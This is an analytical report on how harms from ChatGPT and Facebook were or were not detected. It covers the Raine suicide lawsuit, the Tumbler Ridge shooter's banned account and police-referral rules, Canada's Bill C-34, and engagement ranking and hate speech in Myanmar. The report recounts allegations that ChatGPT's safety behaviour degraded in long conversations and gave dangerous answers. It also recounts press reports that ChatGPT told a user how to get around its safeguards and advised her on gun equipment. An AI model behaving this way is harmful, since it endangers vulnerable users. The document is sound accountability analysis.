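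Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August 2025. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that their son Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, began to confide in it that autumn, and was spending nearly four hours a day on it by March 2025. They also allege that he mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. The second number is hard to interpret because some of those mentions presumably came in messages that urged him to get help.

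OpenAI's moderation software is a classifier that scores messages and images for categories such as self-harm, violence and sexual content. The complaint gives these figures for Adam's messages:

- 377 were flagged for self-harm.
- 181 of them scored above 50% confidence.
- 23 of them scored above 90%.

Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory also recorded that he was 16.

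The scores remain allegations, however the lawyers obtained them. The complaint describes them as records that OpenAI's systems made at the time. But *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) shows that the same figures appeared in the original complaint. OpenAI had not yet had to hand over any records at that point, so the lawyers may have produced the scores themselves by running Adam's saved chats through the moderation tool that OpenAI offers to outside developers. If so, the scores would show what OpenAI's software could detect, but not what information anyone at the company had at the time.

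### Why a message score is not an assessment of a person

A score of 90% means the classifier is 90% confident that a message belongs in the self-harm category, not that the writer has a 90% chance of attempting suicide. A student's question about a suicide in a novel may score high, and a farewell from someone in real danger may score close to zero. According to the complaint, the last image Adam uploaded, on the day he died, scored 0% for self-harm risk, although months of earlier messages made its meaning plain. The lawyers also cite OpenAI's claim that the tool can detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy, but that figure is for classifying content rather than identifying people at risk.

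OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that a request that looks ordinary on its own can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress. A clinician assessing suicide risk would ask about a patient's history, plans and circumstances, and whether things were getting worse, but a score for a single message contains almost none of this information.

Adding up the flags for each person gives a little more information. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one ordinary message in 1,000. Somebody who sends 100 messages a week would get a false flag about once every ten weeks, so 20 flags in one week would be a strong reason for staff to read that person's messages. Some people would still reach 20 for harmless reasons, such as a novelist writing about suicide or a student nurse revising for an exam. Staff can use the count to decide whose messages to read first, but not to diagnose anyone.

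Adam's use of ChatGPT rose along with his flags, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, according to the complaint. If a chat here means a message, only about 1% of his messages were flagged in April, and perhaps a similar share in the winter. The rise in flags therefore doesn't prove that a larger share of his messages were about self-harm. But even at 300 messages a day, a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 would produce only about two flags a week, and he had more than 20 a week.

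If OpenAI had sent staff only messages scoring above 90%, they would have received 23 of Adam's over about seven months, or less than one a week. That might have been enough for somebody to open the conversation. But OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of potential suicidal planning, which is about 1.2 million people a week, based on the user total implied by its other figures. Reading all their conversations would take a very large staff, though a company could start with the accounts that had the most flags.

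### What happened after the flags

The Raines allege that OpenAI never stopped any of Adam's conversations, although it had the technical means to stop them, redirect him or flag messages for human review. They point out that ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted text. According to Fortune's (2025) account of the complaint, ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not.

The family also blames changes to ChatGPT's instructions. They allege that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced a rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm with one telling it to give users space to feel heard and not to end the conversation. They say that in February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. The first change was arguably reasonable, since a flat refusal can leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to.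 But it also made the user's safety depend on the model behaving well throughout a very long conversation.

On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that breaks its own rules. OpenAI also said it had sometimes failed to block content because its classifier underestimated how severe the content was. It said it had learned about the weakness in long conversations "over time" but did not say when, so 26 August is the latest possible date for R.

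The complaint suggests why testing before release did not reveal the weakness. The lawyers cite figures from OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5, published that August. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on single-prompt tests of requests for self-harm instructions, but 73.5% on tests with several rounds of conversation. The two tests may also have differed in difficulty, so conversation length may not explain the whole gap. Still, a perfect score on single prompts was poor evidence of how the model would respond to someone who used it for hours a day.

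OpenAI also said that, at the time, a small team reviewed conversations in which its systems detected a user planning to harm others, and could refer imminent threats to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private. Privacy is a serious reason not to involve the police, since people might stop confiding in a chatbot that could send officers to their home. But OpenAI described no staff review of self-harm conversations either, and privacy is a weaker reason for not having one.

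### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI answered the lawsuit on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but argued that a full reading of his chats showed that ChatGPT had not caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI also said that he had described reaching out repeatedly to people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

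OpenAI also attributed the harm partly to Adam's failure to heed warnings and to other people's failure to respond to his distress, and said he had tried to get around ChatGPT's safeguards. According to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was trying to find fault with everyone else and that Adam had used the chatbot as OpenAI had programmed it to work.

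Much of what the two sides assert could be true at once. A chatbot can refer someone to a crisis line 100 times and still give him dangerous answers at other times, a failure that OpenAI itself described in August. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have been at risk without ChatGPT, but they do not show that it made no difference. Similarly, Bergson and colleagues found that chatbots worsened psychosis mostly in people who were already unwell. Adam's chats cannot show what would have happened if he had never used ChatGPT. The sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew cannot have played a part, because he died 13 days before its release.

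### How the deaths became public

Neither company announced these cases. The families read the conversations after the deaths, and their lawsuits made parts of the conversations public. The Raines allege in their complaint that OpenAI's role would have stayed hidden if they had not searched Adam's devices. The public learned of the allegations nearly eight months after Sewell's death and four and a half months after Adam's.

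Harm of this kind is detected only if relatives can unlock a phone, find conversations that their child has not deleted, connect them with the death and are willing to publish them in a court case. None of these steps depends on how serious the harm was. If any of them fails, the case does not enter the public record, so the number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of deaths in which a chatbot was involved.

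A lawsuit also presents the conversations selectively. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the original complaint used portions of Adam's chats that needed more context. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public could not read them, and said it did this to protect sensitive information. By 17 December 2025 the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. Full transcripts would let outsiders check both the 100 referrals and the answers the family objects to.

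### Parental alerts, routing and age prediction

A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI promised new protections for teenagers and people in distress. In late September 2025 it introduced parental controls. *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens* (Jackson, 2025) explains that if a parent and a teenager link their accounts, software looks for signs of possible self-harm and sends the exchange to trained staff, who may then alert the parent by email, text or push notification. OpenAI's August 2025 account had not included human review of conversations flagged for self-harm. The new controls added it, but only for families who link their accounts. *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* reports that the company also began routing sensitive conversations to a model it considered better suited to them.

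OpenAI added age prediction to ChatGPT in January 2026. A model estimates whether a user is under 18 from clues such as the age of the account, the times of day it is active and the topics of conversation. If the model estimates that the user is under 18, ChatGPT automatically applies its teenage settings. OpenAI expanded these settings on 18 August 2026 under the name ChatGPT for Teens. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* that full-time employees review all flagged content and that the company aims to alert parents within an hour.

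Common Sense Media, an organisation that rates technology for families, has tested the alerts twice. In November 2025 it sent messages that explicitly mentioned suicide and self-harm, and the alerts arrived between 24 and more than 48 hours later, or not at all. The second test, reported in *ChatGPT for Teens*, ran from July to September 2026 and used more than 4,000 prompts on several kinds of account.

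For one part of it, testers created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked each to a parent account and plainly disclosed a crisis. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and no parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts work only after accounts have been linked for about three hours, and it added this to its help page. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less than three hours, so their missing alerts don't show whether the system works, but others had been linked for longer.

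Accounts that testers had used for weeks did produce alerts, but only four. Before the August launch, one such account sent 990 prompts, including 541 that psychiatrists had judged to warrant crisis resources. It triggered two alerts, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure. After the launch, another account sent 450 prompts, 251 of them serious by the same standard, and its two alerts came within an hour of the testing on those topics. This suggests that OpenAI had become faster, although two alerts are very little evidence.

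Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend on a build-up of worrying messages rather than on the severity of any one of them. If so, the system may have a different weakness from the one in Adam's case, since it could miss a teenager's first disclosure, however explicit. But the testers saw only the result, so they could not tell whether the classifier had missed a message or a reviewer had read it and decided against an alert. These faults would need different fixes.

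On 201 mental health prompts that warranted a referral, ChatGPT named a crisis hotline in 33% of its replies before the launch and 23% after it, but it encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult more often, in 94% of replies, up from 87%. For suicide and self-harm, where a hotline matters most, it named one in 77% of replies, down from 88%. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model over the summer, so the teenage settings may not have caused these changes.

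Age prediction did worse. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, writing like young teenagers. ChatGPT acknowledged in its replies that the user was 13 but never switched the account to the teenage settings. A parent who sees ChatGPT address a child as a child may wrongly assume that the protections are on. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Engadget that OpenAI had not published the system's error rates. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how many real teenagers it misses.

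OpenAI has tested its newer safety notes, which carry warnings from one conversation to the next. In those tests, safe responses improved by 50% in long suicide and self-harm conversations, and by 39% when the danger emerged across several conversations. OpenAI designed the scenarios itself and did not give the starting rate of safe responses, so readers cannot tell from the percentages how often ChatGPT still fails.

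### The lawsuits through October 2026

More families and users have sued since the seven cases of November 2025. A Canadian mother sued in California over her daughter's death (Law360, *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). A man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). Florida sued in June 2026.

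*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that thirteen more complaints followed on 13 and 14 October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about its products' safety. One of the five private suits concerns the collection of children's data, and the other four concern harm to individual users.

The Raines' case is still pending, and no court has ruled on whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death. The lawyers who filed the four October suits over harm to individual users expect those suits to join the combined California proceeding, the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases.

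Mathias Habib's case, one of those from October, would be harder for a self-harm classifier to detect than Adam's was. Mathias was 15 and, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), had no history of mental health problems. His family alleges that over three months ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. If that account is accurate, OpenAI could not point to earlier risk factors, as it does in the Raine case. Much of the conversation may also have looked like philosophy homework and contained few of the words that trigger a flag.

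## The Tumbler Ridge shooter's banned ChatGPT account

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. About eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence but had not told the police. OpenAI staff had read her flagged conversations, whereas nobody at the company is known to have read Adam Raine's flagged messages. The argument since then has been about what the staff should have done next.

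### The flag, the ban and the second account

Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, summoned OpenAI executives to Ottawa two weeks after the shooting. Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to him on 26 February. An automated system detected the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, and OpenAI passed it to human reviewers to determine whether she had broken its rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer her because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

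She got around the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but it missed her. The company found the second account only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police.

Unusually, the first signal (S) came before the harm (H). The signal dates from June 2025 and the deaths from February 2026, about eight months later. Detection lag is a poor measure here because it runs from the start of the harm, and what mattered was whether OpenAI would recognise the danger before anyone died. The public learned of the ban within two weeks of the shooting.

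### Why banning and referring had different thresholds

A reviewer can decide on a ban from the conversation alone, by checking whether it breaks the rules. Deciding whether to refer the user to the police requires a prediction about what she will do, and most of the evidence for that is outside the conversation. The reviewer would want to know whether the user can get a gun, whether she has threatened anyone and whether her family is worried, but the chat log may show none of this.

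A mistaken report to the police can also do more harm than a mistaken ban. A user who is wrongly banned can switch to a competitor's chatbot, but one who is wrongly reported may have armed officers come to their door over a short story they wrote. It was therefore reasonable for OpenAI to require stronger evidence to report a user than to ban one.

But an account that falls between the two thresholds is only banned. A ban enforces the company's rules but does little to protect anyone who may be in danger. In this case, it probably also left OpenAI knowing less about the user, because she continued on an account the company did not know was hers.

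The word "imminent" caused another problem. The attack came about eight months after the review, so the reviewers may have been right that nothing was imminent in June. A doctor who decides that a patient is not an immediate danger can arrange another appointment. OpenAI closed the account and apparently made no plan to reassess her, so its judgement that she was not yet dangerous became, in effect, permanent.

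### Disagreement among the staff

O'Leary did not mention any disagreement over the decision. Other people have described one, in three versions.

The mildest account comes from Danielle Giansante, in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, an opinion article published by CIPPIC, an internet law clinic at the University of Ottawa. She writes that some employees thought the messages pointed to possible real-world violence and urged the company to alert Canadian police. The families and other plaintiffs suing OpenAI claim more specifically that two employees who reviewed the account believed the user posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the authorities, according to McIntyre (2026) in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*. The government of British Columbia makes the strongest allegation. It alleges that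 the review team recommended a referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leadership refused, according to Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*.

No court has tested these allegations, which differ on how many reviewers wanted a referral. If two reviewers wanted one and others did not, OpenAI settled an ordinary disagreement, perhaps wrongly. If the whole team wanted one and managers overruled it, the people who knew the conversations best had recognised the danger, and the fault was the managers'. OpenAI has not published figures on how often the same reviewers recommended a referral for users who went on to harm nobody, which would also help in judging the decision.

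OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge in the spring that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to the account, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The apology does not show whether anyone overruled the reviewers.

### OpenAI's new referral rules

O'Leary wrote in the letter that OpenAI had already changed its referral criteria and its use of outside experts, and promised several more changes. Most of these changes would have made little difference in June 2025.

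| Change | Likely effect on this case |
|---|---|
| OpenAI can refer a user who has not discussed a target, means and timing | Decisive, by OpenAI's own account |
| Mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases | Possible, if staff really disagreed |
| OpenAI sets up direct contacts with Canadian police | None in June 2025, when OpenAI chose not to call them |
| OpenAI improves its detection of banned users who return | Might have revealed the second account before the shooting |
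| OpenAI periodically reassesses the thresholds of its automated systems | None on the first account, which the system did flag |

The change to the criteria is the most important. People planning violence do not necessarily describe the plan to a chatbot, so a rule that requires a target, a weapon and a date will miss many of them. The new criteria still require an imminent and credible risk, but reviewers can now infer it from less information.

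O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under its new criteria if it discovered the account today. If that is right, the automated system had worked and the reviewers had enough evidence, but the company's earlier rule prevented a referral. Outsiders cannot check the statement without seeing the criteria. OpenAI also made the statement 16 days after the shooting, and the conversations may have looked much more ambiguous to someone reading them in June, who did not know what the user would go on to do.

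O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with the experts "several months ago", so it may have relaxed the criteria before the shooting. In that case, the account already qualified for referral under the new criteria, but its case was closed. O'Leary did not mention any review of old bans under the new criteria. Such a review would take little work compared with scanning every new conversation, and it seems an obvious step whenever a company lowers its threshold for referral.

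Such promises are also hard for outsiders to verify. Giansante noted in May that OpenAI had not yet provided a plan for carrying them out.

### The dispute over a duty to report

No Canadian law clearly requires an AI company to tell the police about a dangerous user. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said it was unacceptable for companies to decide on their own whether to do so, and called for national rules. Sean Fraser, the federal justice minister, said the government would step in if OpenAI did not make changes.

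Giansante, writing for herself rather than for CIPPIC, argues for an enforceable duty. She points out that banks must report transactions linked to money laundering or terrorist financing, and that health professionals have reporting obligations when they believe a patient poses a serious threat. She argues that a company that sets its own threshold and faces no penalty for getting it wrong will tend to do nothing.

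Her point about incentives is convincing, although a penalty can also encourage companies to report too many people. If a company faced fines for missing a dangerous user but none for reporting a harmless one, it would report almost anybody who wrote about violence. Most of those reports would concern innocent people because real attackers are so rare.

A partial answer may be a specialist federal agency like FINTRAC, which analyses reports from Canadian banks and decides what to pass on to the police. Nothing similar exists for chatbots. According to Giansante, talks between Solomon and Altman reportedly covered a related idea, in which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations before anyone notified the police. The company would no longer make the decision, and officers would not be sent to every user it flags, but the experts would be reading private conversations.

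Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, has cited in court a California case that established a duty for psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. According to McIntyre, Stacey argued in an October filing that OpenAI had a comparable duty because some users, including Van Rootselaar, used ChatGPT rather like a therapist. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law.

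That reply may well succeed in court, but it does not address the moral argument, which depends on what the company knew. A therapist has to act because they can recognise the danger a patient has revealed. If the plaintiffs are right, two people at OpenAI had read the conversations and recognised a danger too. The comparison is weaker for the millions of conversations that no person reads, since a therapist has met the patient and can ask further questions.

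A duty could be limited to cases where an employee has read a conversation and judged the threat credible. This would require no extra surveillance and closely fits the plaintiffs' version of this case. But a company could avoid the duty by having its staff review fewer conversations.

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposes lower reporting thresholds. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, published shortly after the Ottawa meeting, he accepts that reporting the account would have been better than banning it, but only in hindsight. He thinks OpenAI should answer for its processes and whether it followed them. He argues that a legal duty to monitor users and report suspicious ones would encourage companies to watch people more closely, and that users could face police investigations over private writing. He expects the same standard would then spread to emails,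 text messages and documents stored online.

Geist's worry about surveillance has less force here than in general, because OpenAI was already scanning conversations and its staff were reading some of them. A duty to report would not have made the company read anything more in June 2025. It might lead to more monitoring in future, since a company liable for missing a threat has a reason to search harder. The comparison with email is less persuasive. An email provider only carries a message, whereas ChatGPT replies to it and may encourage the writer, so its operator is arguably more responsible for what follows.

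Judging a company by whether it followed its own process also has a limit, because OpenAI could have correctly followed a bad rule. Geist partly addresses this by proposing that companies disclose their standards for escalating a case and how many disclosures they make to the police each year. If the standards prove too strict, he would have the government develop uniform ones.

If OpenAI had published its standard before June 2025, someone might have pointed out that few people tell a chatbot the date of an attack. Publication could help some users stay below the threshold, but a company can describe its standard in general terms without listing the phrases that trigger a review. The reform would be easy, and both sides could accept it. But publication alone would not have obliged anyone to call the RCMP, and OpenAI could tighten its criteria again at any time. This is the best reason to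 put some minimum standard into law, provided that someone qualified to sort the reports sees them first.

### Canada's Bill C-34

The federal government reconvened its expert group on online safety in March 2026 to advise on AI and other new issues, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. On 10 June it introduced the Safe Social Media Act (House of Commons of Canada, *Bill C-34*, 2026), which covers chatbots as well as social media. The bill contains no general duty to notify the police, and its approach is closer to Geist's than to Giansante's.

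Under section 51, if a user expresses an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure a person, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Under section 58, operators must give a new regulator their criteria for notifying the police, "if any", and report how many times they have notified them. They must also publish most of this information, but not the circumstances of individual notifications.

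Neither section would clearly have changed what happened in 2025. Section 51 might not have applied, because Giansante describes the flagged conversations as scenarios involving gun violence, and a scenario does not necessarily express an intention. Even if it had applied, the user could have ignored the referral.

Section 58 of the bill would require an operator to report how many times it notified the police, but not how many accounts it reviewed and decided not to refer. OpenAI's June 2025 decision not to refer the shooter's account would not have been counted. A company that notified the police ten times in a year might have reviewed 12 accounts or 12,000, so the regulator could not tell from the required figures whether its threshold for referral was too high. The government could fix this by regulation, since the bill lets it add to the list of required figures.

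Section 51 of the bill requires a chatbot to direct the user to a crisis service, but does not require the operator to send the conversation to anyone. Operators would not have to search proactively for harmful content either, according to *Bill C-34 at a glance*, a summary by the law firm Osler. But in practice, a chatbot can interrupt a user who expresses violent intentions only if software checks each conversation for them. Some critics think the bill already goes too far. *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion article in the Epoch Times, takes section 51 to mean that chatbot services must refer the conversations themselves to crisis services, which might include the RCMP.

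British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the online safety bill could not come soon enough but fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The Deep Dive's *Canada Tables Bill Banning Social Media for Under-16s and Regulating AI Chatbots* reports that officials expected the bill to spend about a year in Parliament and the regulator to take another 18 months to set up, which would put the regulator in place in late 2028.

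The House of Commons heritage committee began hearings in November. Marc Miller, the minister responsible for the bill, cited Tumbler Ridge in his testimony. Geist told the committee on 1 December that the bill provides a strong foundation but leaves 50 key decisions to be made later, 19 by the cabinet and 31 by a commission that does not yet exist (*Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, 2026). As of 5 December, one day of public testimony remained, and the committee will consider amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). Most of the public argument has been about the bill's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, so the police-notification clauses may get little attention.

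### The lawsuits and the privacy investigation

Thirty new plaintiffs, including survivors of the shooting, sued in September 2026, bringing the number of claims against OpenAI and Altman to 37 (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province filed its own suit in San Francisco later that month. By November there were 41 lawsuits, including one from the local school district.

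OpenAI first argued that courts in British Columbia should hear the cases, because they involve the province's police, mental health treatment, firearms rules and schools. The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California. They also fear that the province's wrongful death rules would leave some families with very little compensation.

On 18 November OpenAI and Altman asked the federal court to dismiss all 41 suits. They argue that they had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games. The free-speech argument mainly concerns what ChatGPT told the user, so it seems weaker against the complaint that employees read the conversations and the company kept silent.

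British Columbia alleges that one phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack. That is possible but hard to establish. Had OpenAI called in June 2025, the police would have received conversations that the company did not consider a plan. They might have visited the home, asked about guns and spoken to the family, or they might have found no grounds to act. The authorities have been looking into the shooter's access to weapons at home and the mental health support available to her, so OpenAI was probably not the only organisation with a chance to intervene.

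The province's privacy commissioner is conducting a separate investigation and has ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the shooting. OpenAI has asked the B.C. Supreme Court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

### What the conversations could reveal

So far the dispute has mostly been about OpenAI's failure to report signs of danger in the shooter's ChatGPT conversations. The chatbot may also have contributed to the violence, but the public cannot judge this while the conversations remain sealed. Mother Jones magazine published two articles about them in the autumn of 2026. According to The Canadian Press's summary, ChatGPT told the user how to get around its safeguards, praised a piece of gun equipment she had made and later advised her on improving it. The second article relies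 on several unnamed sources. If these reports are accurate, ChatGPT did more than fail to discourage her, but a few excerpts from thousands of messages cannot show how it usually responded or whether it influenced her decision to attack.

More evidence may soon be available. On 3 December 2026 Jacqueline Scott Corley, the federal judge hearing the lawsuits, ordered that the conversations be released on 8 December, except those about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had argued for keeping the conversations sealed, partly on the basis of British Columbia's privacy law. Corley noted that nobody in the province had asserted a privacy interest and that the provincial government wanted the records opened. She also said that a central issue in the cases was how ChatGPT responded to a user who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems.

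The release should let outsiders judge how alarming the conversations were and whether ChatGPT encouraged her. If it includes the messages from June 2025, outsiders can also compare those messages with the threshold OpenAI says it applied. The conversations about weapons may be the most important for both judgments, and the two sides have 14 days to propose which parts of them should stay secret. The chat logs will not contain what the reviewers wrote to their managers, so evidence on whether OpenAI's leadership overruled the reviewers, as claimed, will have to come from the company's internal records or from testimony.

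## Facebook's ranking and hate speech in Myanmar, 2012 to 2018

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began what it called clearance operations against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the western state of Rakhine. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. The army killed about 10,000, according to court findings reported in ABC News' *top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya* (2026). For years before, military officers, nationalist monks and ordinary users had described the Rohingya on Facebook as dogs and invaders. Many of these posts were public, unlike the ChatGPT conversations in the earlier cases, so anyone who read Burmese could find them. In mid-2014 Facebook had one moderator for Myanmar who could read Burmese.

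### How Facebook became the internet in Myanmar

Military governments ruled Myanmar from 1962 to 2011 and censored all publications. In 2011 about 0.23% of the population used the internet. A new government then opened up telecommunications, and by 2017 the share had reached 26%, according to Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022). Facebook had an estimated 10 million users in the country in 2016 and 20 million in 2018.

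Smartphones generally came with the Facebook app installed, and shop owners often set up a profile for the buyer. In 2016 the company and a government agency introduced a text-only version of Facebook that people could use without paying for data, while most of the web still cost money. Many people came to use Facebook as their newspaper, search engine and marketplace. The government also made announcements there, which made the rest of the feed look more trustworthy. Someone who read a rumour on Facebook often had nowhere else to check it.

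### Ranking by predicted engagement

Facebook's news feed is a recommender system. When a user opens the app, the software collects posts from friends, groups and pages, predicts how likely this user is to react to each one, and puts the posts with the highest scores at the top. In simplified form, the score is a weighted sum:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + (weight of a share × chance of a share)

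Suppose a like is worth 1 point, a comment 5 and a share 10. A post about road repairs has a 10% chance of a like from a given user, a 1% chance of a comment and a 0.5% chance of a share, so its expected score is 0.20. For a false rumour about a Muslim shopkeeper, the chances are 6%, 6% and 4%, and the expected score is 0.76. The rumour ranks higher in the feed even though the user is less likely to like it. More people then see it and react, which can raise the software's predictions for the next users.

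These numbers are invented, but Facebook did use unequal weights. From 2017, an emoji reaction, including the angry face, counted as five likes, according to internal documents that the Washington Post reported on in 2021.

The formula counts a comment the same whether the writer agrees with the post or is appalled by it. Activists in Myanmar ran into this problem with Panzagar ("flower speech"), a campaign against hate speech that began in 2014. Facebook supported it by releasing stickers, small pictures that users could post under hateful content to call for peace. One activist who promoted the campaign told Amnesty International that the algorithms counted the stickers as a sign that people were enjoying a post, and so showed it to more people. In the example above, if stickers raised the chance of a comment on the rumour from 6% to 8%, the rumour's score would rise from 0.76 to 0.86.

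The activist's explanation fits how engagement ranking works, but Facebook has not published figures showing how much the stickers increased the reach of hateful posts. The stickers may also have calmed some readers.

### Warnings from 2012 to 2017

Amnesty International and a Reuters investigation of August 2018 document most of the main warnings.

| Date | Warning | Facebook's response |
|---|---|---|
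| June 2012 | The International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, reports inflammatory rhetoric online during deadly violence in Rakhine, but thinks too few people are online for it to be decisive | None known |
| From 2012 | The company's own studies indicate that its algorithms could cause serious harm offline | No adequate action, according to Amnesty |
| November 2013 | Aela Callan, a documentary maker, raises hate speech in Myanmar with a Facebook vice-president | By her account, he does not connect her with anyone who can deal with it |
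| Mid-2014 | Activists from Myanmar are in contact with staff through a private Facebook group | Staff admit that the company has one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar, in Dublin |
| July 2014 | A false rape accusation on Facebook sets off riots in Mandalay, in which two people die | The government cannot reach the company and blocks the site. Facebook supports the sticker campaign |
| 2014 | Matt Schissler, an academic in Myanmar, writes that social media could strengthen the justifications for mass violence | Schissler speaks to staff in California in March 2015 |
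| 2015 | David Madden, a technology entrepreneur in Myanmar, tells staff that Facebook could play the part that radio played in the Rwandan genocide | Facebook launches a Burmese interface that year, but still has only a handful of Burmese-speaking moderators |
| 2016 | Internal research on extremism finds that "our recommendation systems grow the problem" | No adequate action, according to Amnesty |

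These warnings differ in strength. The Crisis Group did not address its report to Facebook, and its doubt about the internet's influence was reasonable in 2012. The internal research of 2016 concerned extremist groups outside Myanmar, so it showed a general risk rather than what was happening in Myanmar. But activists gave Facebook specific warnings, many of them in person. Amnesty International reports that some activists told the company it risked contributing to a genocide.

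The riots in Mandalay should have made it clear that a Facebook post could lead to deaths in Myanmar. U Wirathu, a prominent monk, had shared the accusation with the comment that "all Burmans must be ready". When Amnesty International asked Meta (the company's name since 2021) what it did after the riots, Meta replied that it could not discuss the years before 2017 because of pending lawsuits. It is therefore unclear whether senior managers disbelieved the warnings, thought the stickers were enough or gave little attention to a small market.

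Facebook still relied on outsiders to detect dangerous messages after the killing began. In September 2017 chain messages spread through its Messenger app, some warning Buddhists of an imminent Muslim attack and others warning Muslims of a Buddhist one. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said in an interview the following April that the company's systems had detected the messages. Six organisations from Myanmar replied in an open letter that they, not Facebook's systems, had found and reported the messages, which had kept spreading for days. Zuckerberg apologised for not making their role clear.

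The five dates are hard to fix here because hatred of the Rohingya is much older than Facebook. If H is the date of the first known deaths linked to a particular post, it is July 2014. Facebook publicly recognised the problem in April 2018, when Zuckerberg told the US Senate that the company needed to do more, so the detection lag was nearly four years. Callan's meeting shows that at least one executive had heard of the problem before the deaths in Mandalay. On 27 August 2018, a year after the army's campaign began, Facebook banned Min Aung Hlaing, the commander of the army, and 19 other people and organisations. The army lost its largest audiences, but much other hate speech remained.

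### Why Facebook could not see the harm

One moderator could have read at most a tiny share of what people in Myanmar posted, and Facebook was slow to hire more, though accounts differ on how slow. An investigation cited by Amnesty International found that five Burmese speakers were monitoring Myanmar's 18 million users in April 2018, but the company told US legislators that June that it had added "dozens" over the previous two years. The figures may differ because one includes contractors and the other only employees. The company has never said how many Burmese-speaking moderators it had during the atrocities.

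Software did little to help detect hate speech in Burmese, partly because most phones in Myanmar used a font called Zawgyi instead of Unicode, the international standard for storing text. Unicode gives every Burmese character its own code, and Zawgyi reuses some of those codes for different shapes. The same sentence typed on two phones could therefore look identical on each screen but reach Facebook as two different strings of codes. A classifier trained on one encoding would not work on text in the other, and a search for a slur in one encoding would miss it in the other. Zawgyi phones could also garble instructions written in Unicode, including those for reporting a post. By 2019 Facebook had built software to convert between the two.

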